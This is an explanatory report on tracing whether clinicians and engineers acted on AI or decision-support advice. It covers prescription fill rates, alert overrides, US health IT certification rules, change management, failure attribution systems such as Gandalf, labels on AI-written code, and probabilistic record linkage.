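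*Primary Medication Non-Adherence* (Fischer et al., 2010) compared 195,930 electronic prescriptions with insurance claims. Patients filled 78% of all the prescriptions and 72% of those for new medications. They did not fill 31.4% of new prescriptions for diabetes. The data are old, and insurance claims can miss drugs that patients paid for themselves, so the true unfilled rate may have been lower. But if a similar rate applied to the metformin service, close to a third of patients newly prescribed the drug would never have collected it, even when the doctor had accepted the card and signed the order.

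A model trained on accepted cards and later blood tests would then learn partly from patients who never took the drug. If their blood sugar didn't fall, the model might learn that 500 mg is too low a dose. Dispensing data would remove some of these cases, but it usually has to be matched to prescriptions by details such as patient, drug and date, which can link the wrong records or miss correct matches.

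A filled prescription is only evidence that the patient had the tablets. Metformin can upset the stomach, and some patients cut the dose or stop taking it. A late refill may suggest missed doses, but the patient could also have had tablets left over from an earlier prescription. Asking the patient is often the only way to find out, though people forget and may not want to admit they stopped.

### Reading override rates

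Hospitals have much more experience counting overridden alerts than tracing prescriptions to patients. In the studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The studies covered different kinds of alerts and hospitals, so these ranges do not describe a typical hospital.

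Suppose clinicians at two hospitals override 90 of every 100 alerts about kidney function. The feedback messages from both hospitals would look the same, whether or not the overrides were appropriate. If 95% of the overrides at the first hospital are appropriate, between four and five of the 100 alerts end in an inappropriate override. The main problem there is unnecessary alerts, and the developer should make the alert fire less often. If only 30% are appropriate at the second hospital, 63 of the 100 alerts end in an inappropriate override, and patients may be getting doses that are too high.

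Override reasons can help separate the two cases, but a busy clinician may choose whichever reason closes the window fastest. Judging whether an override was appropriate generally requires someone with clinical training to read the patient's record. That is expensive, so a developer could review a random sample of overrides instead of all of them. The sample should also include accepted cards, because neither counting nor reviewing overrides would reveal that a clinician had accepted a wrong dose without checking it.

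Appropriateness is also a judgement about the decision, not the patient's health. Finding out whether the advice improved care usually requires a trial.

### The American certification rule

CDS Hooks relies on voluntary cooperation, but US regulation goes further for some kinds of decision support. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying electronic health record software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. The HTI-1 rule added a criterion for decision support, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), which developers had to meet by the end of 2024 to keep a basic part of their certification.

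The criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires certified software to let users give electronic feedback on what the rule calls evidence-based decision support interventions. The software must also let a limited set of users export this feedback in a computer-readable format. The export must include at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, any feedback the user gave, the date and the location.

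"Action taken" could cover more than the two outcomes in CDS Hooks. A software company could use it to record that a doctor chose 500 mg once a day, though the rule doesn't require that much detail. The minimum list doesn't include the patient or the result of the treatment, so the export alone cannot connect advice to the patient's outcome. The rule requires the software to have this function, but hospitals don't have to use it, and those that do can keep the export to themselves. A company that supplies the advice has no right to the data under this clause.

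The feedback clause has never covered AI models. It applies to evidence-based interventions, and the criterion lists predictive interventions separately. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quotes the definition of a predictive intervention, which covers technology that derives relationships from training data to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. That would include a machine-learning model that recommends doses.

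In the metformin case, the clause would have required the hospital's software to collect feedback on the service if a programmer had written it as a fixed rule based on a published guideline. The clause would not have applied if a model had learned to recommend the same dose from patient records, even though the doctor might see an identical card.

HTI-1 placed different duties on predictive tools. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offered such a tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", which are facts about who built it, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer maintains it. Some covered what happened after deployment, including how well the tool worked on local data and whether anyone had evaluated its effect on deaths or length of stay, but the software could mark several attributes,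 including these two, as unavailable. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. None of these duties required the software to collect clinicians' responses to individual recommendations.

### What HTI-5 changed

On 29 December 2025, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revising seven others. It would revise the decision support criterion by deleting the source attributes and the risk management duties.

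The proposal would have kept the feedback clause but renumbered it from paragraph (b)(11)(ii)(C) to (b)(11)(ii)(B), because the office wanted to delete the paragraph before it. The office did not propose extending the clause to predictive tools.

ASTP/ONC's reasons for deleting the source attributes included reports from software developers that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. The office also cited a lack of public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at one since early 2025, or that the requirement had improved patient care. It had earlier estimated that greater transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years through better sepsis tools alone.

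The lack of public evidence is a weak argument. The decision support criterion did not require anyone to count how often staff opened these descriptions or to publish the result, so staff could have used them without the office finding out. The developers' account is more direct evidence, but it comes from companies that had to pay for compliance. The office required the descriptions without arranging to learn whether people used them, which left it in much the same position as a developer whose advice people carry out elsewhere.

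The final rule was significantly scaled back from the proposal but kept most of its core aims, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 criteria and revises seven. The rule kept the proposed cuts to the AI provisions. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it removes the AI "model cards", a common name for the source attributes, and Nonalgorithmic reports that it also removes the risk management duties.

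The feedback clause probably survived, because the office had proposed to keep it and the final rule made fewer cuts than the proposal. This is an inference from the proposal and accounts of the final rule, not from the clause's amended wording, so a hospital or software company that depends on the clause should check paragraph (b)(11)(ii) of the amended regulation.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was due for publication on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect 60 days after publication and some parts on 1 January 2027, so the earlier requirements still applied in early December.

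If the clause survived with its old scope, US certification still requires software to collect feedback on fixed rules but not on AI models. Another recent rule, HTI-4, added a criterion that ONC lists as "Workflow triggers for decision support interventions-clients", a title that suggests the kind of connection CDS Hooks provides. Requiring record systems to support that connection would make it easier to bring outside AI services into hospitals. It would not guarantee feedback unless the criterion also made feedback mandatory, because the standard only recommends it (a "SHOULD").

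A developer of a predictive tool therefore has to get feedback through its contract with the hospital. CDS Hooks already calls for the two sides to negotiate a service agreement about what patient data the service will receive and how it will protect that data. The same agreement could require identifiers on every card, a report of which cards the software displayed, the dose on the signed order, and any RxFill message from the pharmacy.

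## IT change management: tying changes to requests and failures

In a well-run IT department, an engineer fills in a change record before changing a server. This ticket describes the change, names the person who approved it and later gives the result. Engineers can copy the ticket's number into their code and into reports of later outages, which connects a request to its consequences. If the change began with advice from an AI assistant, the same records can include the identifier of that advice.

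### One change from request to closure

ING, a Dutch bank with more than 15,000 engineers, has a five-stage process for changes. An engineer logs the change, assesses its risk, asks for approval, carries it out in an agreed time window and checks that it worked (Kapel, Cruz and colleagues, 2024, *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes*). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in 2025, requires financial companies to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their IT systems (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Change*).

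The engineer in the database case did none of this. Suppose the company had a process like ING's, and the assistant had labelled its advice ADV-731. The records might look like this:

| Stage | What staff record | Where the advice appears |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Ticket CHG-2041: raise the connection limit on the orders database from 200 to 300 | "ADV-731 recommended 400. Chose 300 to save memory." |
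| Assessment | The memory that 300 connections need, and how to undo the change | The assessor can open ADV-731 from the ticket |
| Approval | The approver's name and the time | As above |
| Implementation | A commit with CHG-2041 in its message, and a deployment log with the commit, server and time | Found through the ticket number |
| Closure | Orders have resumed; closed as successful | Found through the ticket number |
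| Outage two days later | Incident INC-588, "caused by change" CHG-2041 | Found through the ticket number |

The engineer enters the advice's ID, ADV-731, only once, on the change ticket. Anyone investigating the outage can then trace the incident to the change and the change to the advice. The best time to enter the ID is when logging the change, because the engineer still remembers why they chose the value 300.

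The identifier should have its own field on the ticket, with an option for "no AI advice used". Otherwise, a blank field could mean either that the engineer used no AI advice or that they forgot to record it.

The chain of records breaks wherever one tool doesn't pass the ticket number to the next. For companies whose deployment software isn't connected to their tickets, *FIXME* (2021) describes searching the text of each ticket for the name of the installed software and, if that fails, using the name from similar tickets. At the bank ING, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues could find data from the automated release system for only 23.1% of changes, and the field naming each change's product was filled in about half the time.

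### The check afterwards

When ING's engineers close a change, they mark it as successful, successful with problems, failed or cancelled. Of 91,000 changes in the second half of 2022, 95% closed successfully. But Kapel and colleagues point out that a change can still cause an incident after it closes successfully, and CHG-2041 would have been such a change.

A second check, a few days after the first, would catch more of these failures. At ING, 94% of the incidents that engineers linked to a change occurred within three days of it. An earlier study at IBM found that 93% occurred within 15 days, so a company should set the date of its second check from its own records. Even that date may be too early, because engineers made these links by hand and may be less likely to connect an outage with a change from a month ago than with one from yesterday.

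Some of the links are wrong. An engineer at ING who decides that a change caused an incident enters the change's number on the incident ticket, usually under pressure to restore the service. Kapel, Cruz and colleagues found about 4,000 changes that seemed to have caused incidents, then discovered that about 700 of them were fixes. In the database case, someone might end the outage by lowering the limit to 250 under a new ticket, CHG-2058. A program that treated every change number on the incident ticket as a cause would wrongly count the repair along with the original change.

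Engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, put more work into linking changes to failures. After an incident, they must write a report that gives the root cause and links to the commits responsible. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) started with 377 reports of incidents caused by changes. After experts checked the links, the study kept only the reliable ones, which left 149 risky commits. About 5% of all commits to production led to an incident with such a report. These reports are also a good place to ask whether anyone involved had acted on AI advice, because the engineers are already reconstructing what they did.

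### Finding changes nobody recorded

In the original version of the database case, the engineer typed the new limit into a terminal and didn't open a ticket. The company could discover the change in three ways.

It could compare the server's live settings with its declared ones. Many companies keep their servers' intended configuration in files under version control. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, does this, and *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that more than half of the commits Wikimedia staff made in response to incidents went to the repository that holds this configuration. These commits were small, with a median of six changed lines. If the database company's repository declares a limit of 200 and the server is running with 300, a program that compares the two every hour will report the difference.

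This comparison covers only declared settings. It misses a change that an engineer makes and reverses between two checks, and it doesn't show who made a change or why. Some configuration tools correct the difference automatically. Here that would reset the limit to 200, and the database could start refusing orders again with no obvious explanation.

A second method is to monitor files with a program that calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each important file and raises an alert when the hash changes. The program would detect the new limit if the engineer had edited the database's configuration file. However, in some databases, including MySQL, an administrator can change the connection limit in the running server's memory without editing any file. Ordinary software updates also alter many files at once, so staff may stop reading the alerts. A new hash shows only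 that a file has changed, so the company needs a saved copy of the old file to learn that the limit used to be 200.

The third method is to reconcile audit logs with approved tickets. For each administrator action in the log, a program looks for a ticket that covers that server at that time, and reports any action without one. The log also identifies the account that made the change, although a shared account may not identify the person. The method misses actions that the server doesn't log, and a vague ticket can be matched to the wrong change. If a colleague had an approved ticket for "database maintenance" that night, the program might match the new limit to it. The program can also wrongly report an emergency change, because the engineer may not write the ticket until the next morning, so it should wait a day before reporting an unmatched action.

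None of these methods would reveal that the change began with AI advice. They can only give the company a reason to ask the engineer about it while the engineer still remembers. Unlike a chat log, a complete audit log can also provide good evidence that nobody touched the setting. That would rule out "followed" and "modified" for ADV-731, but it wouldn't show whether the engineer rejected the advice or forgot it.

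The number of changes made without a ticket is hard to know. The ING and Prime Video studies started from tickets and incident reports, so they do not count changes that were never recorded.

### Tracing a failure to one of many changes

Even when every change has a ticket, someone has to work out which one caused an outage. Google has attributed roughly 70% of its outages to changes, but any given change may still be unlikely to cause one. Kapel and colleagues found that engineers had linked only 2.4% of 175,000 changes at ING to a serious incident.

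The most recent change before an incident is an obvious suspect, but it is often not the cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which presents an AI agent for investigating failures, instructs the agent to treat changes made within minutes before an alert as "prime root cause suspects". In all 153 cases that Kapel, Cruz and colleagues tested at ING, the incident came within an hour of the change that caused it. Yet the last change before the incident was the cause in only 9.8% of them, because ING was making about 500 changes a day and others often came in between. Blaming the last change had been right 30% of the time at IBM.

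Results improved somewhat when the researchers also considered clues such as whether the same team handled the change and the incident, and how many words the two tickets shared. The true cause then came first in 22.2% of cases and among the first five in 56.9%.

They then used similar clues to look for links that engineers had failed to record. On old records with known answers, about 52% of the links their best method proposed were correct. Engineers reviewed 12 of the new links it proposed and accepted none. A simpler method based on shared words had been right less than 12% of the time on the old records, but it got 9 of 37 new links right. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that a method's accuracy on links people have already found may not predict its accuracy on the rest.

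### Microsoft's Gandalf

Microsoft had more success by using data from the machines instead of the words on tickets. When it updates the software behind Azure, it installs the new version on a few machines first, then on more and more. Each rollout takes hours or days, and by 2018 more than 300 were taking place every day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that watches for faults during rollouts, decides which rollout caused them and stops it.

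Gandalf groups error messages into types of fault and predicts how often each type should occur, based on the previous 30 days. It treats a type of fault as an anomaly when its count is more than four standard deviations from the prediction. Each fault on a machine then counts as a vote for blaming every update installed on that machine before the fault, and as a veto against blaming any update installed afterwards, since a cause must come first.

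For each update, Gandalf counts the votes from faults that came within 1 hour, 24 hours and 72 hours of installation, and from all faults since installation. If these counts are P₁ to P₄, and B is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before installation, the update's score is:

S = 8 log r₁ + 4 log r₂ + 2 log r₃ + log r₄, where rᵢ = (Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)

A time window contributes to the score only if its votes outnumber the vetoes. Suppose one machine had a certain fault before an update, five had it within an hour afterwards, and nine had it within a day, with no more after that. With natural logarithms, the score is 8 log 2.5 + 7 log 4.5, or about 17.9. If all nine faults had instead come between two and three days after the update, only the last two windows would count, and the score would be 3 log 4.5, or about 4.5. If nine machines instead of one had had the fault before the update,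 the score would be zero.

Gandalf next checks where the faults occurred. If fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had it while receiving the update, Gandalf rules out that update. Location matters because many updates go out at around the same time, and Li and colleagues report that including it improved precision by 77%. Gandalf also gradually reduces the blame on older updates. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether the damage is wide enough to stop the rollout.

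In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' software. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%. Its reported recall, the share of real problems it caught, was 100%, but this means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf could have missed smaller problems.

For updates to the services that manage those machines, the reported precision was 94.9% and the recall 99.8%. The precision fits the published counts, since 2 of Gandalf's 39 alarms were false, but the recall doesn't. Gandalf caught 37 real problems and missed 2, a recall of about 95%. The 99.8% looks like the share of all 1,200 or so deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing. A recall of 95% is still very good, but it means Gandalf missed about 5% of real problems, not the 0.2% that the published figure implies.

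Gandalf could also attribute a failure to the wrong update. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder without any immediate effect. Later a customer updated their operating system, which needed the folder, and Gandalf attributed the resulting failure to the second update. In another case, a team wrongly insisted from experience that some failures had nothing to do with its update, and the release manager overruled Gandalf. When the update reached the next group of machines, Gandalf flagged it again, and the team investigated and found that the update was at fault.

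Gandalf's method would do little to explain the orders database failure. Both possible causes, the higher connection limit and the nightly report, affected the only server that failed, so they would get the same location score. The report would probably score higher on timing if it started later, but starting later wouldn't make it the cause. If the company had raised the limit on fifty servers and run the report on only five of them, it could have compared failures on servers with and without the report.

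### Newer systems

Meta, which owns Facebook, makes this comparison part of every rollout. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes health checks that compare machines with a change to similar machines without it, using measures such as error rates and memory use. Both groups run at the same time, so a rise in traffic affects them equally. If the changed machines do worse, most of Meta's systems automatically return them to the previous version.

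Meta also evaluates its checks by matching their results each day with what happened next, including what an engineer did about the alert and whether the team retried the change after the system reversed it. A retry suggests that the change was sound and the alarm false, although an engineer in a hurry might retry a bad change too. Owners can test a revised check against 30 days of past data before using it. Over a year, these and other improvements reduced the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found that the real rate was only slightly higher. The false positive rate doesn't measure how many bad changes the checks let through.

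*Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (Chraim, Janzing and Evans, 2026) describes work at AWS that used past alerts to build a graph of which network events tend to lead to which others. When something fails, a program works backwards through the graph and scores the possible causes. Its answer included the right cause for 30 of 35 incidents and was exactly right for 26. With so few incidents, the true rate of including the right cause could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 94%.

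Many studies in this field leave out the failures that are hardest to trace. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) examines a large technology company where engineers submit tens of thousands of code changes a day, but it covers only outages that the company could attribute to a single change. Prime Video's 149 commits are also the ones with the clearest links. If the connection limit and the nightly report together used up the server's memory, the outage probably wouldn't appear in data like this, and a model trained on it would learn little about failures with two causes.

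These systems also depend on changes passing through software that records them. Every code and configuration change that enters production at Meta has to pass the health checks. An engineer who follows an assistant's advice in a terminal may be working outside any such system, on a single server with nothing to compare it to.

### Why the change failure rate cannot judge advice

Companies often summarise how their changes turn out with the change fail rate, often called the change failure rate. DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams and is unrelated to the European act with the same initials, popularised the measure. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines it as the share of deployments that require immediate intervention, usually reversing the change or rushing out a fix. If 40 of 1,000 deployments need this, the rate is 4%.

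Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that DORA's researchers came to see the change failure rate as a stand-in for the amount of rework a team has to do. In 2024 they added a separate measure, the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that are unplanned and happen because of an incident. The software consultancy Thoughtworks, in *DORA metrics*, treats a worsening rework rate as an early warning about unchecked AI-assisted development. This use is reasonable because a warning only has to prompt a team to look more closely.

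Judging the advice itself is much harder, because the change failure rate doesn't separate changes that followed advice from changes that modified it or were made without any. Apache DevLake's *DORA*, which documents an open-source tool for calculating the rate, defines it as the number of deployments linked to an incident divided by the number of all deployments. The change to the orders database would probably not affect the rate at all. The engineer typed the new limit by hand, so there was no deployment to count, and nobody had to intervene until two days later.

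The change failure rate can also fall while the number of failures rises. Suppose an assistant helps a team make 1,500 deployments instead of 1,000, and failures rise from 40 to 45. The rate drops from 4% to 3%, although customers suffer five more failures.

Identifiers on tickets would allow a fairer but still inconclusive comparison. Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 deployments followed AI advice and 8 of them failed, while 32 of the other 900 failed. The failure rate would be 8% with AI advice and 3.6% without it. The advice could still have prevented failures, because engineers may have asked for help mainly with difficult changes.

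This kind of selection seems to occur in practice. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that developers reversed code from the AI agents Claude Code and Aider less often than human-written code, and code from the agent OpenHands slightly more often. The study's preferred explanation for the overall pattern is that developers give these agents more bug fixing and maintenance than other work. To separate the effect of the advice from the choice of task, a company would have to randomise who gets the advice.

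The rate also excludes harm from advice that people wrongly ignored. If the engineer had rejected ADV-731 and left the limit at 200, the company would have had no failed change to count.

Comparing rates between companies is even less useful. ING's 2.4% is a share of tickets and includes only serious incidents, while Prime Video's 5% is a share of commits. Harvey also warns against comparing very different applications and against using the metrics as targets, which tempts teams to game them. A team with a target could lower its rate by not linking incidents to changes.

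### Labels on AI-written code

Unlike other advice, code is often copied word for word, so it should be easier to trace than a recommendation about a server. The simplest of several labelling schemes is a trailer, a line at the end of a commit's message. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a trailer that names Claude as a co-author and can include the model. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7,786,771 commits with this trailer from 13 months of public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had to discard 1.6 million because they didn't identify the author's account.

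Some projects ask people to add labels themselves. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes one that requires contributors to state whether code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. These labels separate code that someone accepted unchanged from code they altered, but only in broad categories.

A trailer applies to a whole commit, which may contain hundreds of lines by a person and ten by AI. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the code editor company Cursor, instead defines a record of which lines came from an AI and which model wrote them. It can label the author of each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The record can also include a link to the conversation that produced the code. This link is the closest thing here to a shared identifier, because it connects the code to the advice. The specification doesn't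 cover code quality.

Version 0.1.0 of the specification dates from January 2026. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams and placed the specification in its "Assess" category.

Labels fare differently when people edit or move the code:

| What happens | Commit trailer | Agent Trace record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits its own code | Covers the whole commit | Lists the lines |
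| An engineer edits a few lines first | Stays, but doesn't show which lines changed | Can mark the lines as mixed, if the tool detects the edit |
| A colleague later reformats the file | Stays on the old commit | A search by line leads to the newer commit, which may have no record |
| Someone moves the lines to another file | Doesn't move with them | Can still be matched by a hash if the text is identical |
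| Someone combines several commits into one (a "squash merge") | May disappear | Depends on the tool, since the draft sets no rule |
| An engineer pastes code from a chat window | Missing unless the engineer adds it | Missing unless a tool records the paste |

The last row is the most important for advice that people carry out themselves. Suppose the database company keeps its connection limit in a version-controlled file. The engineer copies a line from the chat that sets the limit to 400, changes the number to 300 and commits it under their own name. The commit has no trailer, and the code editor can't detect that the line came from an assistant. Even if someone created an Agent Trace record and marked the line as mixed, the record wouldn't contain the original 400, so the company would have to follow the link to the conversation to find it. A hash of the assistant's line wouldn't match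 the committed line, because changing one digit changes the hash.

The assistant could partly solve this with little effort by including the advice's identifier in the text it expects people to copy, for instance as a comment reading "ADV-731" above the setting. The comment would survive pasting, a change to the setting's number and a squash merge. Engineers could still delete it, and some file formats, such as JSON, don't allow comments.

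### How much goes unlabelled

Researchers who count labels generally treat the result as a minimum. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) explains that trailers and AI agents' user accounts don't reveal suggestions accepted inside an editor, or code that an AI wrote on someone's computer and that person committed. The researchers behind the census of 180 million repositories combined several methods to find 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but warned that there could be more. They called for a standard label for AI-written code in Git.

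AI use is rarely labelled where people have to disclose it themselves. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project. In the median quantum computing project, 0.43% of pull requests from 2026 included a disclosure of AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median mainstream scientific project. All eight mainstream projects asked for disclosure but only three of the eleven quantum ones did, so the gap may reflect the rules more than the amount of AI use. One person's habits can also distort the figures. In one project, half of the commits from 2026 carried a disclosure, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

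*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits by students in three years of a university course. Some students mentioned AI tools in their written descriptions, but no commit in any year had an AI co-author trailer. Students on one course may not resemble professional engineers, but *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found something similar in open-source projects, where developers often mentioned AI tools but rarely credited them with writing code. Some developers were deliberately vague because they feared their peers would react badly.

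Software can sometimes identify the author of unlabelled code by its style and structure. *AgenTag* (2026) found that this works well for the agents Codex, Copilot and Devin, even without their explicit markers. Claude Code was harder to recognise, scoring 0.45 without the markers and 0.72 with them. But the test used code that agents had submitted, and a few lines pasted into a person's own work would give a classifier much less to analyse.

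These studies can't measure what share of AI-written code goes unlabelled, because they have no independent count of AI-written code. A company that stores its assistant's answers could estimate this share for its own staff by taking a random sample of answers that contain code, searching its repositories for the same lines, and counting how many of the matching commits lack a label. An exact search would miss lines that engineers rewrote before committing, so the estimate would leave out many cases in which they modified the advice.

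## Matching advice to actions without a shared identifier

Most advice reaches people without an identifier, and those who do get one often forget to copy it. A company that wants to know what happened has to compare advice records with action records and judge which ones belong together. Statisticians call this record linkage. Health researchers have long used it because hospitals, pharmacies and death registers often store one person's records under different numbers.

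In the database case, the assistant advised raising the connection limit on the orders database and restarting the server, and the engineer made the change without copying any code. Suppose the company's audit logs and tickets list 10,000 changes over about fifty days, and exactly one of them is the engineer's change.

### Exact matching

The simplest method links two records only if certain fields match exactly. In *Probabilistic record linkage*, Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015) try this on two small files that describe the same four people. Matching on first and last names finds only one of the four, because the files differ in capital letters, hyphens, nicknames and spelling. According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, exact methods typically produce few false matches, because two different people rarely share a full set of details, but these methods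 miss many true matches.

Cleaning the data first helps. If the advice record names the server "orders-db-01" and the log has "ordersdb01", removing the punctuation makes them match. A program can also accept near matches by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other. On the scale that Sayers and colleagues use, where 1 is a perfect match, "Steele" and "Steel" score 0.83. This works well for surnames but badly for server names. "orders-db-01" and "ordersdb01", which are the same server, also score 0.83, while "orders-db-01" and "orders-db-02", which are different servers, score 0.92.

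### The Fellegi-Sunter method

Most probabilistic linkage still uses the method Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969 in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. The method weighs each field as evidence of whether two records belong together, using two probabilities. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong together, which is below 1 because people make typing errors or act late. The u-probability is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records are unrelated.

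For the database case, the company might use these invented values:

| Field | m | u | m ÷ u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 9.9 | −4.3 |
| Time within a day of the advice | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 5.5 | −3.3 |
| Type of change | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 3.0 | −2.2 |

If the company has about 1,000 machines, an unrelated change has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being on the orders database, so a true match is 950 times as likely as an unrelated change to agree on the server name. When a field differs, the ratio is (1 − m) ÷ (1 − u), which for the type of change is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or 0.22. The weights are the base-2 logarithms of these ratios, so a program can add them up, and each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

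If all three fields agree, the ratios multiply to 950 × 45 × 8 = 342,000. That sounds conclusive, but there are 9,999 wrong candidates and only one right one, so the odds before looking at any field were 1 to 9,999. Multiplying the two gives:

342,000 ÷ 9,999 ≈ 34

The odds are about 34 to 1 that this is the right change, a probability of 97%. The result depends heavily on what the engineer did:

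| What the engineer did | Fields that agree | Odds of a match | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the limit and restarted that night | All three | 34 to 1 | 97% |
| Changed the limit on the running server and skipped the restart, which the log lists as a different type | Server and time | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |
| Followed the advice two days later | Server and type | 0.08 to 1 | 7% |
| Skipped the restart and acted two days later | Server only | 0.002 to 1 | 0.2% |

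Fellegi and Sunter classify each pair of records as a link, a non-link or a possible link. The company sets two thresholds, linking pairs above the upper one and discarding pairs below the lower one, and a person reviews those in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that ranking pairs by the ratio of m to u leaves the fewest to review for any chosen rates of false and missed links. With thresholds at 90% and 10%, the company would link the first case in the table automatically, review the second and discard the other two.

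Sayers and colleagues describe a study that estimated the m and u values by first linking patient records that shared a hospital or health service number, then counting how often the other details in those records agreed. The database company could do the same with any tickets on which engineers did copy the advice's identifier.

The 97% also depends on assumptions that may fail. If the orders database is a busy server that accounts for 1% of all changes, a match on its name is much weaker evidence, and the probability falls to 77%. The method also assumes that coincidences in different fields are independent, but during an outage several engineers may change the same server on the same night. If half of the unrelated changes to the orders database came within a day of the advice, the probability would be 58%. The prior odds are also uncertain, because the company doesn't usually know that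 a matching change exists. If engineers act on only 60% of the assistant's advice, the probability after a perfect agreement is 95%, but the company would need to know that 60% rate before it could measure it.

Comparing every piece of advice with every change is also slow. With 10,000 of each, there are 100 million pairs, so programs usually compare only records that already share something, such as the server. Requiring the same server misses every case in which the engineer applied the advice to a different one.

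### Why matching on content loses modified advice

The engineer who skipped the restart used the assistant's advice just as much as the one who followed it exactly. But the probability of a match fell from 97% to 49% because the program counted the change as evidence that the records were unrelated. Adding the recommended value as a fourth field would make this worse, because the engineer set the limit to 300, which would count against a match, instead of the recommended 400, which would count strongly for one.

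Suppose engineers act on 600 out of 1,000 recommendations, 400 of them exactly as advised and 200 with modifications. If the program links 90% of the exact cases (360) and 60% of the modified ones (120), exact compliance seems to make up 75% of the actions instead of the true 67%. Of the 120 actions the program misses, 80 are the engineers' corrections, which the developer most needs to see.

A better approach is to match on details that a modification doesn't alter, such as the server, the time and the engineer's account, and then use the content to judge adherence. With only the server and time, the exact and modified changes would each have a match probability of 81%. Adding an account name with an m of 0.90 and a u of 0.02 would raise both above 99%, if the accounts aren't shared. However, any remaining false links will look like modified advice, because an unrelated change to the same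 server will rarely match what the assistant recommended.

### What linkage errors do to the follow rate

A company that calculates a follow rate from linked records treats a link as proof that someone acted and the lack of a link as proof that nobody did. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, explain that when researchers do this with death registers, a missed link makes a dead person seem alive, a false link can make a living person seem dead, and the two errors partly cancel out.

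In the example above, the program found 480 of the 600 recommendations that engineers acted on, or 80%. Suppose it also links 20 of the other 400, or 5%, to unrelated changes. It then reports links for 500 of the 1,000 recommendations, so a true follow rate of 60% appears as 50%. The direction of the error depends on the true rate. At a true rate of 20%, missed links and false links would cancel out, and a true rate of 5% would appear as almost 9%.

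Limiting false links to 5% of ignored recommendations is a demanding standard. The program compares each recommendation with 10,000 changes, so it can make only one mistake in about 200,000 comparisons. Because so many pairs are unrelated, almost any method will reject a very high share of them. *Data linkage in medical research* therefore recommends judging a method by the share of true matches it finds and the share of its links that are correct.

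If the company knows both error rates, it can recover the true follow rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false link rate) ÷ (share of real matches found − false link rate)

= (0.50 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014), in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, applied the same correction to 85,203 people who had been in prison in New South Wales. Linkage to a death index found 5,137 deaths. To measure the linkage errors, they used 7,869 prisoners already known from prison records to be alive or dead. Linkage detected 88.4% of the deaths in this group and wrongly reported 0.3% of the living prisoners as dead. Correcting for these errors raised the total to 5,540 deaths.

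The correction rests on several assumptions, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, stress that the error rates must come from data that resemble the main study. The database company could measure what share of true matches its program finds by hiding the identifiers on tickets that have them and running the program again. However, engineers who copy identifiers probably keep tidier records than their colleagues, so this test would overstate that share. To estimate false links, the company could move each recommendation's date back two months and match it against the changes from that time, since any link found that way would be false.

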